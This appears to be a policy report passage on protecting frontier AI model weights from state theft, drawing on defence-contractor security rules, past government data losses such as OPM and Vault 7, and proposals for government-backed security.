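Defence contractors come under the National Industrial Security Program, which a 1993 executive order created. A firm that needs classified information for its work must first get a facility clearance, the government's decision that the firm as a whole can be trusted with it. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor the firm for a particular need.

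The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency examines the firm's ownership, its record and the people who run it. The senior executive, the security officer and the official in charge of insider threats need personal clearances, and so does each employee who will handle classified material. The firm has to train these people and report suspicious approaches from foreigners and information that casts doubt on a cleared employee.

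A foreign-owned firm can still qualify for secret government work. If the owner could influence how the firm handles secrets, the US government can require outside American directors or restrict the owner's access. The American arm of BAE Systems, a British company, does secret work for the Pentagon under an agreement that relies on outside directors. In the strictest arrangements, American citizens with security clearances exercise the owner's voting rights.

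The same agency inspects cleared firms and rates their security from unsatisfactory to superior. It can suspend or withdraw a firm's clearance, and the firm would then lose its classified work. The government pays to investigate contractors' staff. The firm pays for its own guards, alarms and secure rooms, but can usually recover a share of these costs through the prices it charges the government.

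### The files next door

The programme protects classified information, but much of what a foreign air force would want to know about an aircraft is unclassified. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation industry who had a home in Canada, helped two hackers in China steal this kind of information. Between 2008 and 2014 he told them which people and companies to target. Once they had broken in, he looked through lists of stolen file names, picked out the useful files, and translated some of the stolen data from English into Chinese.

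The group stole data on Boeing's C-17 military transport aircraft and on the F-22 and F-35 fighters. In a report that American investigators later obtained, the hackers claimed to have spent 2.7 million yuan, or roughly $400,000, to take 630,000 C-17 files totalling about 65 gigabytes. They contrasted this with the billions of dollars the United States had spent developing the aircraft. Su pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring to hack into protected computers and illegally export military data, and was sentenced to 46 months in prison.

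The hackers had a reason to exaggerate how much they achieved and how little they spent. But if the figure is roughly right, they carried out a state-level operation on a budget that RAND would expect a crime syndicate to have. Copying 65 gigabytes at one megabyte a second would take only 18 hours.

Later thefts followed the same pattern. In 2016 an intruder took about 30 gigabytes, including some F-35 data, from an Australian subcontractor with around 50 staff and one person looking after its computers. In 2018 the Washington Post reported that Chinese government hackers had taken 614 gigabytes from a contractor working on submarine warfare for the US Navy. The files were on an unclassified network, although officials said that together they revealed enough to be considered classified.

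In these cases the intruders do not appear to have reached the separate networks that hold classified files. This suggests that isolating those networks works, but the evidence is weak because the government might keep a successful theft of classified data secret. For an AI company, the closest equivalent to the C-17 files would be the design documents and code that researchers use every day, outside the restricted systems that store the weights.

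### Checking what contractors claim

From the end of 2017, the Pentagon required contractors to protect sensitive unclassified data with 110 security measures from a federal list. It took most contractors' word that they complied. In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently use basic measures such as strong passwords and a second proof of identity at login.

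A contractor's self-assessment can be far from accurate. In 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts firm, reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. According to the US Department of Justice, a consultant told the firm the next year that the correct score was −142, but it did not correct its report until 2023, after receiving a subpoena. The firm paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

The Pentagon checks its contractors' security through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. At the first level, firms with the least sensitive data assess themselves every year against 15 basic requirements. At the second, firms must meet 110 requirements, and most will need an independent assessor to check them every three years. At the third, government assessors also check 24 further requirements meant to protect against skilled and persistent attackers. The Pentagon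 estimated in 2024 that more than 76,000 firms would need the independent certificate and about 1,500 would need the third level.

The requirement began to appear in new contracts on 10 November 2025, mostly as self-assessment. The second phase was due to start a year later and make independent certificates a normal condition of the relevant contracts. The programme should apply in full from November 2028, nine years after the Pentagon announced it. The Pentagon estimated that a small firm would spend about $105,000 on each three-year cycle of independent assessment, excluding the cost of the security itself.

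CMMC would probably have made Su's work harder, but it would not protect most contractors from a state. Even RAND's list for SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders, has more than twice as many controls as CMMC Level 2.

### The two models applied to an AI company

| | Nuclear plant | Defence contractor | AI company today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threat | The NRC, advised by intelligence agencies | Government agencies, through rules and contracts | The company, in its own framework |
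| Who inspects | The NRC | A government agency for classified work; mostly private assessors for other sensitive data | Mainly the company and outsiders it chooses |
| Who pays | The operator and its customers | The government for staff investigations; the contractor for most of the rest, with some recovery through prices | The company |
| Who responds to an attack | The plant's guards, then police and federal forces | The contractor, which must report a cyberattack on military data within 72 hours | The company, which usually decides whether to call the FBI |

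The most useful lesson from nuclear plants for AI is that a government can specify the attacker a company must defeat. An agency might tell every frontier company to assume that the attacker knows of ten software flaws the company hasn't discovered, has the help of two employees, and has a year to work. The public rule could describe the attacker in general terms, and cleared security staff could read the exact numbers. Companies would then have to design against the same attacker, and an inspector could judge whether their defences would defeat it.

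The Commission's distinction between trucks and missiles is more helpful for AI than a blanket exemption for enemies of the United States, which would make little sense when foreign states are the main attackers that companies can't stop. A company can reasonably defend against a foreign state that sends fraudulent emails or bribes an engineer, as it would against a criminal who did the same. It can't intercept a foreign service's communications or search government files for a planted employee's past, so those tasks would fall to the government.

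Anthropic has in effect exempted itself from defending against sophisticated insiders and states that use novel attacks. The NRC could point to air defences when it excused nuclear plant operators from shooting down aircraft, but no government agency has agreed that Anthropic's exclusion is reasonable or taken responsibility for the attackers it leaves out. Nobody outside an AI company routinely watches its networks for the attacks that the company says it can't stop.

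A government that adopted the NRC's test would also have to be sceptical of a company's claim that a defence was unreasonable. Courts have held that the NRC may not weigh costs when it decides what protection is adequate, though it may when it considers measures beyond that. Without a similar rule, an AI company could claim that it was unable to carry out a measure when the measure would only delay its next model.

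Mock attacks would suit AI companies well. The companies are few enough that government specialists could test each one every year, and the testers could target a dummy file of weights so that a successful attack would do no harm. The tests would be most informative if the government chose the attackers and the methods. The plants' early failures and MORSECORP's score both suggest that companies overestimate their defences until someone independent checks them. But a government team that found a way to a company's weights would become a target for foreign spies, so the company would need assurances about who kept the results.

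Neither industry's way of funding security would transfer easily to AI companies. A power company can often pass the cost of guards on to local customers, who can't switch to a foreign supplier. AI customers can choose a foreign model, so an AI company could lose more business under the same duty. Defence contractors recover security costs from the government because it is their customer, but most of an AI company's revenue comes from elsewhere. Arnold proposes to treat the spending as "strategic co-investment by the government". That would be easiest to justify for protection that serves the country more than the company, such as defences against military espionage.

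A reporting duty would be cheaper. If the contractors' 72-hour rule had applied to OpenAI in 2023, the company would have had to tell the government about the hacker in its staff forum, instead of deciding for itself that no foreign state was involved. Contractors get some free protection in return. The NSA offers firms with Pentagon contracts services that include blocking connections to known malicious addresses. An AI company with such a contract can already ask for this help.

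### Where the comparison breaks down

An attack on a reactor is hard to miss, but an AI company can't detect the theft of its model weights by checking that the files are still there, because a thief can copy the weights without removing them. Two American fuel factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, are more like AI companies than power stations are, because they hold material that could be used in a bomb and must guard against theft as well as sabotage. But their staff can still detect a theft by counting the material, and police can pursue the thief and recover what was stolen.

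Bulk makes both nuclear fuel and AI model weights somewhat harder to steal. The NRC relaxed several security requirements for experimental plutonium fuel at one power station, partly because each fuel assembly was over 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds. The large file size of model weights helps protect them only while the AI company's connections stay slow. Unlike the bulk of a fuel assembly, this protection weakens as engineers find ways to compress models and move data faster.

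The electricity a nuclear plant sells reveals nothing about how to build a reactor, but an AI company sells answers to millions of customers, and a rival can use those answers to train its own model (distillation), however well the company guards the weights.

Applying the contractors' system to AI companies also faces a legal obstacle. Under the executive order that governs most classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. A company's own research usually doesn't qualify. An AI company that does secret work for the Pentagon can get a facility clearance for that work, but the clearance wouldn't extend to the rest of its laboratory. Congress could change this. The Atomic Energy Act already treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret even if a private person developed it.

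If lawmakers extended the system to frontier research, the rules on foreign ownership would matter immediately. OpenAI's investors include SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's include the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar. Minority stakes like these would not necessarily prevent a clearance, but officials would want to know what information and influence the stakes gave the investors.

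The other difficulty is how quickly AI companies change. A company may replace its best model several times during one three-year round of nuclear exercises or CMMC assessments, and may change its chips and data centres too. A rule that listed technical measures would soon be out of date. It would last longer if it described the attacker instead, since a new model doesn't change how a foreign service recruits an engineer.

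The NRC can also impose security requirements faster than it can write permanent rules. By February 2002 it had ordered operators to strengthen their plants in response to the attacks of September 2001, though it did not make its response a permanent rule until 2007. It could issue those orders because nobody may run a reactor without its licence, and it can order a plant to shut down. No federal agency has those powers over a frontier AI company, and the executive order of June 2026 rules out compulsory licensing.

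## Secrets that governments failed to keep

If officials are going to set security rules for AI companies and inspect them, they should be good at keeping secrets themselves. The US government's record is mixed at best. Between 2012 and 2017, it lost the background files of more than 21 million people, and the NSA and the CIA each lost a collection of hacking tools. AI companies would depend on the same parts of government for vetting and secret technical advice.

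### The clearance files

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human resources agency, ran most security clearance investigations until 2019. Its files included applicants' questionnaires. According to the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), intruders took background investigation data on 21.5 million people, the personnel records of 4.2 million and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. US officials blamed China.

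Identity Week's *OPM slammed in Congressional report on biometric leak* reports that intruders first entered OPM's network in July 2012. In March 2014, the Department of Homeland Security noticed data leaving the network. OPM's staff watched the intruders for two months and then expelled them, but missed a second intruder who had logged in that May with a contractor's credentials and who copied the background files over the summer. OPM discovered the second intrusion in April 2015, about 11 months after it began.

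Every major federal system was supposed to have a security authorization, a formal decision, made after testing, that the system was safe to run. Esser, an audit official in the OPM inspector general's office, told the Senate that agencies had to renew these every three years unless they had a mature system of continuous monitoring, which OPM lacked. In 2014, 11 of OPM's 47 major systems had no valid authorization. The agency's director, Katherine Archuleta, kept them running even though the inspector general had recommended that she consider shutting them down, a recommendation she acknowledged in *OPM Data Breach Part II* (2015). By November 2015, after the breach, as many as 23 systems had no valid authorization, according to *OPM OIG audit finds significant problems remain* (2015).

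Federal rules also required staff to log in with both an identity card and a password, but none of the 47 systems enforced this. OPM finished introducing a second proof of identity for all users only after the theft. In 2015 it spent $7 million on cybersecurity, or about 33 cents for each person whose background data it had lost.

In a report for the House Oversight Committee, its Republican staff called the OPM breach preventable and blamed a failure of "culture and leadership, not technology". The Cyber Safety Review Board later reached a similar conclusion about Microsoft. The committee's senior Democrat objected that the report paid too little attention to contractors. The objection is fair, since the second intruder got in with a contractor's login, but the inspector general had been warning OPM about its own systems for years.

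A foreign intelligence service can use the stolen files to find cleared Americans who have debts or family abroad. The files can also expose spies. The Washington Post reported in 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn officers from the embassy in Beijing because China could check which embassy staff were missing from the State Department's background files. If AI researchers needed clearances, the government would hold similar files on them. Clearances might keep some spies out of AI companies, but anyone who stole the files would have a list of researchers to approach and their weaknesses.

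### The NSA's tools in other hands

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the NSA. The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013. Some of the tools broke into firewalls, the devices that filter traffic at the edge of a network, and one used a flaw in Cisco's firewalls that the company had not known about.

The NSA has never publicly explained how it lost the tools. Reuters reported in September 2016 that investigators suspected an NSA employee or contractor had left them on a remote computer about three years earlier. That person admitted the mistake soon afterward. The agency watched for foreign spies using the tools, saw none, and did not warn the manufacturers. If this account is right, the NSA knew of the exposure for about three years while Cisco's customers remained at risk.

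Insiders are another possible source of the Shadow Brokers' leak. Harold Martin, a contractor, took home as much as 50 terabytes of files over two decades, and Nghia Pho, who helped develop hacking tools, took secret material home for about five years. Both men went to prison, but prosecutors charged neither with supplying the group, which still hasn't been publicly identified.

After Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, the agency adopted new rules to stop another insider. In August 2016, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access and did not consistently lock its server racks. Nobody has shown that either lapse led to this loss. RAND also included cutting access among its urgent steps for AI companies.

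The Shadow Brokers published the most damaging tool, EternalBlue, in April 2017. It used a flaw in how Windows computers share files to let an attacker run code on another machine without a password. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years, and had told Microsoft about the flaw after learning that the tool had been stolen. Microsoft issued a fix on 14 March, a month before the tool's publication.

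On 12 May someone released WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files and demanded a ransom. It used EternalBlue to copy itself from one machine to the next, so nobody had to open an attachment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health service trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

NotPetya followed in June. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Inside a company's network, it spread using EternalBlue and passwords stolen from the memory of infected machines. The passwords got it into computers that already had Microsoft's fix. It made files permanently unreadable. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion.

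WannaCry's victims had 59 days to install the fix before the attack, and Britain's National Audit Office found that basic precautions would have protected the health service. The NSA was therefore only partly at fault. But if it had told Microsoft when it first found the flaw, users would have had years to update.

### Fix the flaw or use it

The NSA breaks into foreign computers and helps protect American ones, and both often run the same software. Suppose it knows of a flaw in a networking product that an AI company and a foreign ministry both use. If it tells the manufacturer, the company becomes safer, but the NSA can no longer use the flaw to break into the ministry. If it says nothing, another state may find the flaw and use it to steal the company's model.

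The US government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and published its current charter in November 2017. The main steps are:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five more to say whether they agree.
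3. If they disagree, their experts discuss the case. A board drawn from ten departments and agencies then looks for a consensus, and votes if it can't find one.
4. An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, officials try to tell the manufacturer within seven business days. If it is to withhold, the board reconsiders the flaw every year.

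The board weighs a flaw's value for spying and law enforcement against how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much harm they could do with it. The Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments have seats, so the spying agencies can't decide alone. But the agency that wants to keep a flaw secret usually knows most about its value, and agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers can exempt a flaw from the process.

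In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them, or how dangerous the rest were. The government's first unclassified annual report on the process recorded 39 disclosures in the 2023 fiscal year and did not give the number of flaws withheld.

Keeping a flaw secret is safest when nobody else is likely to find it, and researchers disagree about how likely that is. In 2017 a RAND study of one private collection of flaws found that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of them within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, using public records of bug reports, put the figure at 15 to 20 per cent. At a constant yearly rate, the chance of someone else finding a given flaw within five years would be about 25 per cent on RAND's figure and at least 56 per cent on theirs. The two studies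 looked at different kinds of flaws, and a collector keeps the ones that are hard to find, so RAND's figure is probably closer to the true rate for the NSA's stockpile.

AI should raise both numbers. In November 2026 Senator Mark Warner said that AI was making it possible to find flaws "at unprecedented speed", according to WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*. Governments have less reason to keep a flaw secret as rival states' models become able to find it too.

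The conflict of interest also affects the testing of new models. The NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency may use a capable model to find many flaws that nobody else knows about. An AI company that wants those flaws fixed would have to get that promise in writing before handing over the model.

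### The CIA's development network

On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had the CIA's hacking tools, in a collection it called Vault 7. The files described previously undisclosed flaws in Windows and in Apple's and Google's phone software, according to TechTarget. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an internal inquiry, called it the largest data loss in the agency's history. It estimated that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in the spring of 2016. The range is wide because the network kept too few records to show what had been taken.

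The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks almost a year later. If the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead of a publisher, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It thought the agency might also fail to notice the theft of the vast majority of data on its mission systems, the networks that individual units ran for their own work.

The CIA already monitored users' activity on its main office network, and a 2012 presidential policy required agencies to monitor the use of classified networks. But the CIA did not require monitoring on mission systems, so DevLAN, the network that held the tools, complied with all of the agency's own requirements. Officials had certified and accredited DevLAN, unlike the OPM systems that lacked required certificates, but it was still insecure. An AI company could likewise get government accreditation for a building or network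 and remain badly exposed.

The task force described daily security as "woefully lax". Staff shared administrators' passwords. Nothing effective stopped them from copying files to removable drives, and old data stayed available to users indefinitely. Most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments. The unit had been in a hurry to build new weapons, and its culture "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security", a description that could easily fit an AI laboratory.

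The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the final versions of the tools, which were in a better-protected folder called Gold. WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when newer ones in Gold would have been easier to use. Gold was also several terabytes, which made it harder to take. This gives some support to RAND's advice to keep model weights in a few restricted places and use their size to make them harder to steal. The leaked files came from a source code repository and a site where staff shared documents, the kinds of places where an AI company's algorithmic insights are found.

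In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had worked in the unit, of the theft. Schulte had a clearance, and the task force found that the CIA had failed to act on warning signs about people with access to its secrets. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered possessing images of child abuse. Linwei Ding got less than one year for stealing Google's trade secrets. The government protected its files no better than Google did, but it could threaten a thief with a much longer prison sentence.

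### A smaller CISA and older machines

CISA is the main federal agency that defends computer networks without also attacking foreign ones, so it has less reason than the NSA to keep a flaw secret. It has lost close to a third of its workforce since January 2025. In 2025 the White House asked Congress to cut CISA's budget by almost $500 million, or about a sixth. House appropriators proposed a much smaller cut.

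CISA has also had less access to the newest AI. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations to find and fix their own flaws. CISA was not among them, although other agencies were using the model, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but the agency, which advises power plants and banks, could not run it to see which of their systems it would break. When CISA can do less, companies must rely more on the NSA, which has divided interests.

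Finding flaws faster also strains old government systems. In November 2026 a network that NSA staff use to share classified information went down. The agency said it had been doing routine maintenance. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the failure to fixes for PHP, a common language for websites. He told Congress there was no sign of an outside attacker, according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*, and warned that older systems were becoming obsolete faster. Hurrying to install fixes gives attackers less time, but it may take down a network that an agency's own staff need.

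### "Not in weeks but in hours"

On 11 June 2026, Warner said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and US Cyber Command.

Warner made the remark at an open Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI and the economy. The committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a trade association and three research or policy institutes. Rudd was not one of them, so nobody at the hearing could confirm what he had said. Some later accounts, such as Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*, placed the remark in an Intelligence Committee hearing, which would have made it sound more like an official disclosure. Warner was vice-chairman of that committee at the time.

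The Economist quoted the remark, and social media users presented it as the NSA confirming a breach. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* quotes the response of Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article: "it would be a mistake to read that literally". He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out those caveats.

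An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a milder account, published in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested highly sensitive systems together and that Mythos had identified some flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

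The two accounts differ on the most important point, which is whether Mythos broke into the systems or only found flaws in them, a much easier task. Nobody has said publicly whether the testers gave Mythos a login or the systems' source code, or whether it worked on live networks or copies. Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*, an unsigned blog post, suggests copies are more likely but offers no evidence. Classified networks are generally air-gapped, so a real attacker would first need an insider or a smuggled device.

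Warner also had a reason to choose the dramatic version, because he was arguing that the country should not rely on voluntary testing by AI companies. He has since called for a law requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities, according to Walsh (2026), in *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are*.

The official's account is the safer one to believe. It still suggests that classified systems contain flaws that a capable model can find quickly, so an AI company shouldn't assume that a network built to government standards would be free of them. The agencies deserve credit for looking for these flaws.

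### The secrets that stayed secret

These losses are a biased sample. Governments hold a great many secrets, and the public hears about one mainly when someone loses it. About four million Americans have clearances. If only one in a million betrayed a secret each year, there would be about four cases a year, enough to make the system look hopeless. At the same rate, a company where 30 people can access the model weights would expect one case every 33,000 years. The company's real risk would be far higher, because a foreign intelligence service would concentrate on those 30 people, but the size of government still explains some of its bad record.

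An institution can keep an algorithmic insight secret for decades. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, worked out a practical form of public-key encryption in 1973, and the agency did not reveal this until 1997. Its advantage lasted only about four years, however, because American academics published the same method in 1977.

Other secrets that governments seemed to have kept had been stolen without their noticing. Thousands of people at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, kept its work from the Germans and then from the public until the 1970s. But one of them, John Cairncross, passed decoded messages to Moscow during the war. A state that steals a secret has no reason to announce it. The sample is therefore biased in both directions, because it leaves out both the secrets that governments kept and those that foreign services stole undetected.

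OPM and the CIA lost files from networks they ran themselves, which is a good argument against moving an AI company's weights onto a government network. It is a weaker argument against accepting warnings from intercepted messages, since an agency that protects its own files badly can still intercept something useful. The argument against letting the government vet a company's employees falls between these two in strength. Government files may expose a planted employee whom a private investigator would miss, but Schulte passed the government's checks, and OPM lost the results of millions of other checks.

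Three measures could provide better evidence. The team that tested Mythos on classified systems could run the same test on the AI companies' networks, with the same starting access, and compare how far Mythos got in each. The NSA could offer its free protective services to a random half of the contractors that apply, make the rest wait, and compare the number of intrusions in the two groups. Agencies could publish how many applicants they had turned away over suspected links to foreign services, without naming anyone.

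Governments publish little about their security failures because a list of weaknesses helps attackers and embarrasses the government. Part of the CIA's report on Vault 7 is public only because prosecutors used it in court. Senator Ron Wyden obtained that part, heavily redacted, from the Justice Department and released it in 2020. *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, published by his office, adds that Congress had exempted intelligence agencies from the federal cybersecurity rules, trusting them to do more than the rules required. Wyden called the exemption a mistake.

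Outsiders can't compare the security of AI companies and government agencies because both redact their weaknesses, but someone with access to both could. The Cyber Safety Review Board made a similar comparison between Microsoft and its competitors before the government dismissed the board's members. A congressional committee could examine agencies and companies in secret and publish only which had done better.

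## Proposals for a national effort to secure AI

No federal law requires AI companies in general to keep out foreign spies. Many people who have studied the problem want the US government to do more, but they disagree about how much. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on model weights, wants agencies to develop the defences that companies lack and to leave open whether anyone must use them. A 2026 agenda from a group of security specialists adds joint spending and, where necessary, binding requirements. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who warned the company's board about foreign theft, expects the government to direct the most advanced work itself.

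### Getting SL5 ready in advance

Nevo's plan, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, appeared in 2025 in a collection from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. It would give the United States the means to protect AI at SL5 quickly if necessary. The White House's National Security Council and science office would coordinate the work over two to three years.

| Area | Main actions | Agencies |
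|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Release government methods against tampering and leaking emissions; fund secure chips; map suppliers and shipping routes; perhaps stockpile critical parts | Commerce Department, CISA or CAISI, National Science Foundation, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) |
| Software | Share methods for finding flaws in code; replace insecure components; prove mathematically that programs behave as specified | NSA, CISA, DARPA |
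| People | Screen staff with sensitive access; advise on access controls; help employees who receive threats | CISA, CAISI, Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Facilities | Study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, build small pilots, then build full-scale sites | Defence, energy, homeland security and commerce departments |
| Security operations | Stage mock attacks every quarter; report on foreign threats; speed up clearances | NSA, US Cyber Command, CIA and other intelligence agencies |

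A company could accept or refuse most of this help, but the data centres and the mock attacks go further. The government would own the full-scale data centres and run them with companies, much as the Energy Department runs its national laboratories. Nevo estimates the cost at tens of billions of dollars but gives no breakdown or completion date. In the quarterly mock attacks, the attackers would use zero-days, break into buildings and log in with employees' credentials, and the company would have to fix the worst problems quickly.

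Using a secret flaw in such an exercise would reveal it to the company, so an agency would have to be willing to give it up. The NSA might therefore withhold its best tools, and the tests would then show less about how the company would fare against a top-priority operation.

The pilot sites would run finished models but not train them. They could also house a model found after training to be dangerous, but this would protect it only from later thefts, because the weights would already have spent weeks or months in a less secure data centre.

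Nevo's proposal relies heavily on CISA, which has a part in the hardware, software and personnel work. CISA has since lost close to a third of its staff. Screening workers may also require new exceptions in employment law. Nevo cites nuclear power as a precedent, since federal rules already provide for checks on workers there.

### Shared costs and shared duties

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. After initial interviews, 14 workshop participants scored possible priorities for importance, and another seven experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. The team calculated cost-effectiveness from these scores and from how much work was already under way.

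| Priority | Rank for importance | Rank for cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 1 | Outside the top ten |
| Sharing information about threats and incidents | 2 | 6 |
| Confidential computing | 4 | Outside the top ten |
| Public-private partnerships | 6 | Outside the top ten |
| Specifications for expert mock attacks | Outside the top ten | 2 |
| Security standards | Outside the top ten | 7 |
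| Government-supported background checks | Outside the top ten | 10 |

The most cost-effective item was an online library of security guidance, which would be useful but would not stop an intelligence service. A government that funded only the cheapest improvements would therefore leave out the two priorities most directly related to state attackers. Sharing information is the only item in this table that is on both lists, which is a good reason to start with it.

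Several of the authors could profit from the recommendations. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells mock attacks and security assessments to AI companies and governments, and Lahav and Omer Nevo own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Everett Smith co-founded a company that monitors AI agents, which the agenda also covers. RAND gave independent reviewers these disclosures and asked them to look for bias. These interests are a reason to discount the high ranking of mock attacks more than the high ranking of deterrence, which Irregular doesn't sell.

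The participants ranked the priorities, but individual specialists wrote the arguments for each. The chapter on partnerships estimates that private investment could take a company to SL3 in about one year and to SL4 in two to three, but that SL5 would take at least five years and require active help from national security agencies. According to the chapter, only the government can run secure sites with classified protections, provide counterintelligence and set common rules for every company.

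The claim about counterintelligence is sound because a company can't buy those powers, but the claim about sites is too strong. The SL5 Task Force's draft shows that a company could build most of such a facility itself.

Gekker and colleagues suggest several ways the government could help companies improve their security. Companies could use secure sites at the Energy Department's laboratories, which already protect nuclear secrets. The government could subsidise security spending or promise to buy from companies that reach a given level of security. It could also set a minimum standard for all companies, so that careful ones did not lose business to careless ones. Finally, it could protect companies that followed verified good practice from some lawsuits.

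Such partnerships would need to survive changes of government. Gekker and colleagues note that successful federal partnerships often run for more than 20 years. An agreement that long would outlast many generations of chips and run longer than the 11 years OpenAI has existed.

### Making theft costly

The deterrence strategy that the workshop ranked first would have two parts. A detailed internal policy, mostly classified, would set out how the government would respond to the theft of weights, the sabotage of a data centre or the coercion of a researcher. A shorter public statement would warn other governments to expect consequences such as sanctions, without naming the exact response. Gekker and colleagues say that no office is currently responsible for extending existing deterrence policies to AI.

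A simple model shows what the strategy would have to achieve. Let *s* be the chance that a theft succeeds, *G* its value to the thief, *q* the chance that the United States identifies the thief and responds, and *C* the cost of that response to the thief. A government that cares only about gains and losses will hold back if

*q* × *C* > *s* × *G*

Suppose a model is worth $50 billion to a foreign state, and an attempt to steal it has a 50 per cent chance of success and a 40 per cent chance of drawing an American response. To deter the attempt, the response would have to cost the state more than $62.5 billion, and few sanctions would cost that much. If better defences cut the chance of success to 10 per cent, a penalty above $12.5 billion would be enough. Threats of retaliation are therefore much more useful as a deterrent when the company is already hard to steal from.

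The weak point is *q*. Gekker and colleagues say that the government usually works out who carried out a major cyber operation, though it struggles to prove this in public. But that applies only to operations that somebody noticed. An intelligence service that copies a model's weights undetected and uses them in secret faces little risk of punishment.

Deterrence has worked briefly before. In 2015, after the United States threatened sanctions, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The agreement did not cover spying for national security, which both governments practise, and a state could easily put the theft of a frontier model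 in that category.

A public warning also reveals to foreign intelligence services which targets the government values most, a risk that Gekker and colleagues take seriously. The risk is probably small for model weights, since those services presumably already know the weights are valuable, but a warning that named particular sites or methods could do real harm.

### Rules that tighten as models improve

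*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes rules that become stricter as models become more capable. A company would first have to tell the government about its planned training runs and security measures. Later it might need to submit a risk assessment, and eventually to get approval before training. Its security requirements would also become more specific, and it might need help from intelligence agencies to reach SL4 or SL5.

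The government could enforce these rules by barring companies that refuse to comply from acquiring enough advanced chips to train a frontier model. Only a few firms make such chips, so the restriction would be easier to police than a ban on copying software. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a slow reply might indicate that a chip was busy with an undeclared training run.

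Belfield would apply extra scrutiny to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, such as 10²⁶ operations. A regulator can measure computing before training, whereas a company often learns what a model can do only afterward. But if better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, an equally capable model two years later would need only an eighth as much, putting it well below a fixed threshold and even further below a rising one. Security rules would therefore need a second test based on what a model can do. They would also need to cover algorithmic insights, which don't depend on the size of any one training run.

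Bills in Congress are narrower. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review each one, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model. Reviewers would examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, which is a different question from whether a spy could steal it.

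A Senate bill addresses theft more directly. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would cover companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts if they, or the developer of a model they use, have spent $1 billion on AI research in three years. These suppliers would have to report how they vet staff and protect weights, recertify the report at least every 90 days, and tell the Pentagon about acute national security risks within 72 hours. The bill sets no minimum level of protection, so a company could comply by accurately describing weak security, though the Pentagon could then refuse to buy from it.

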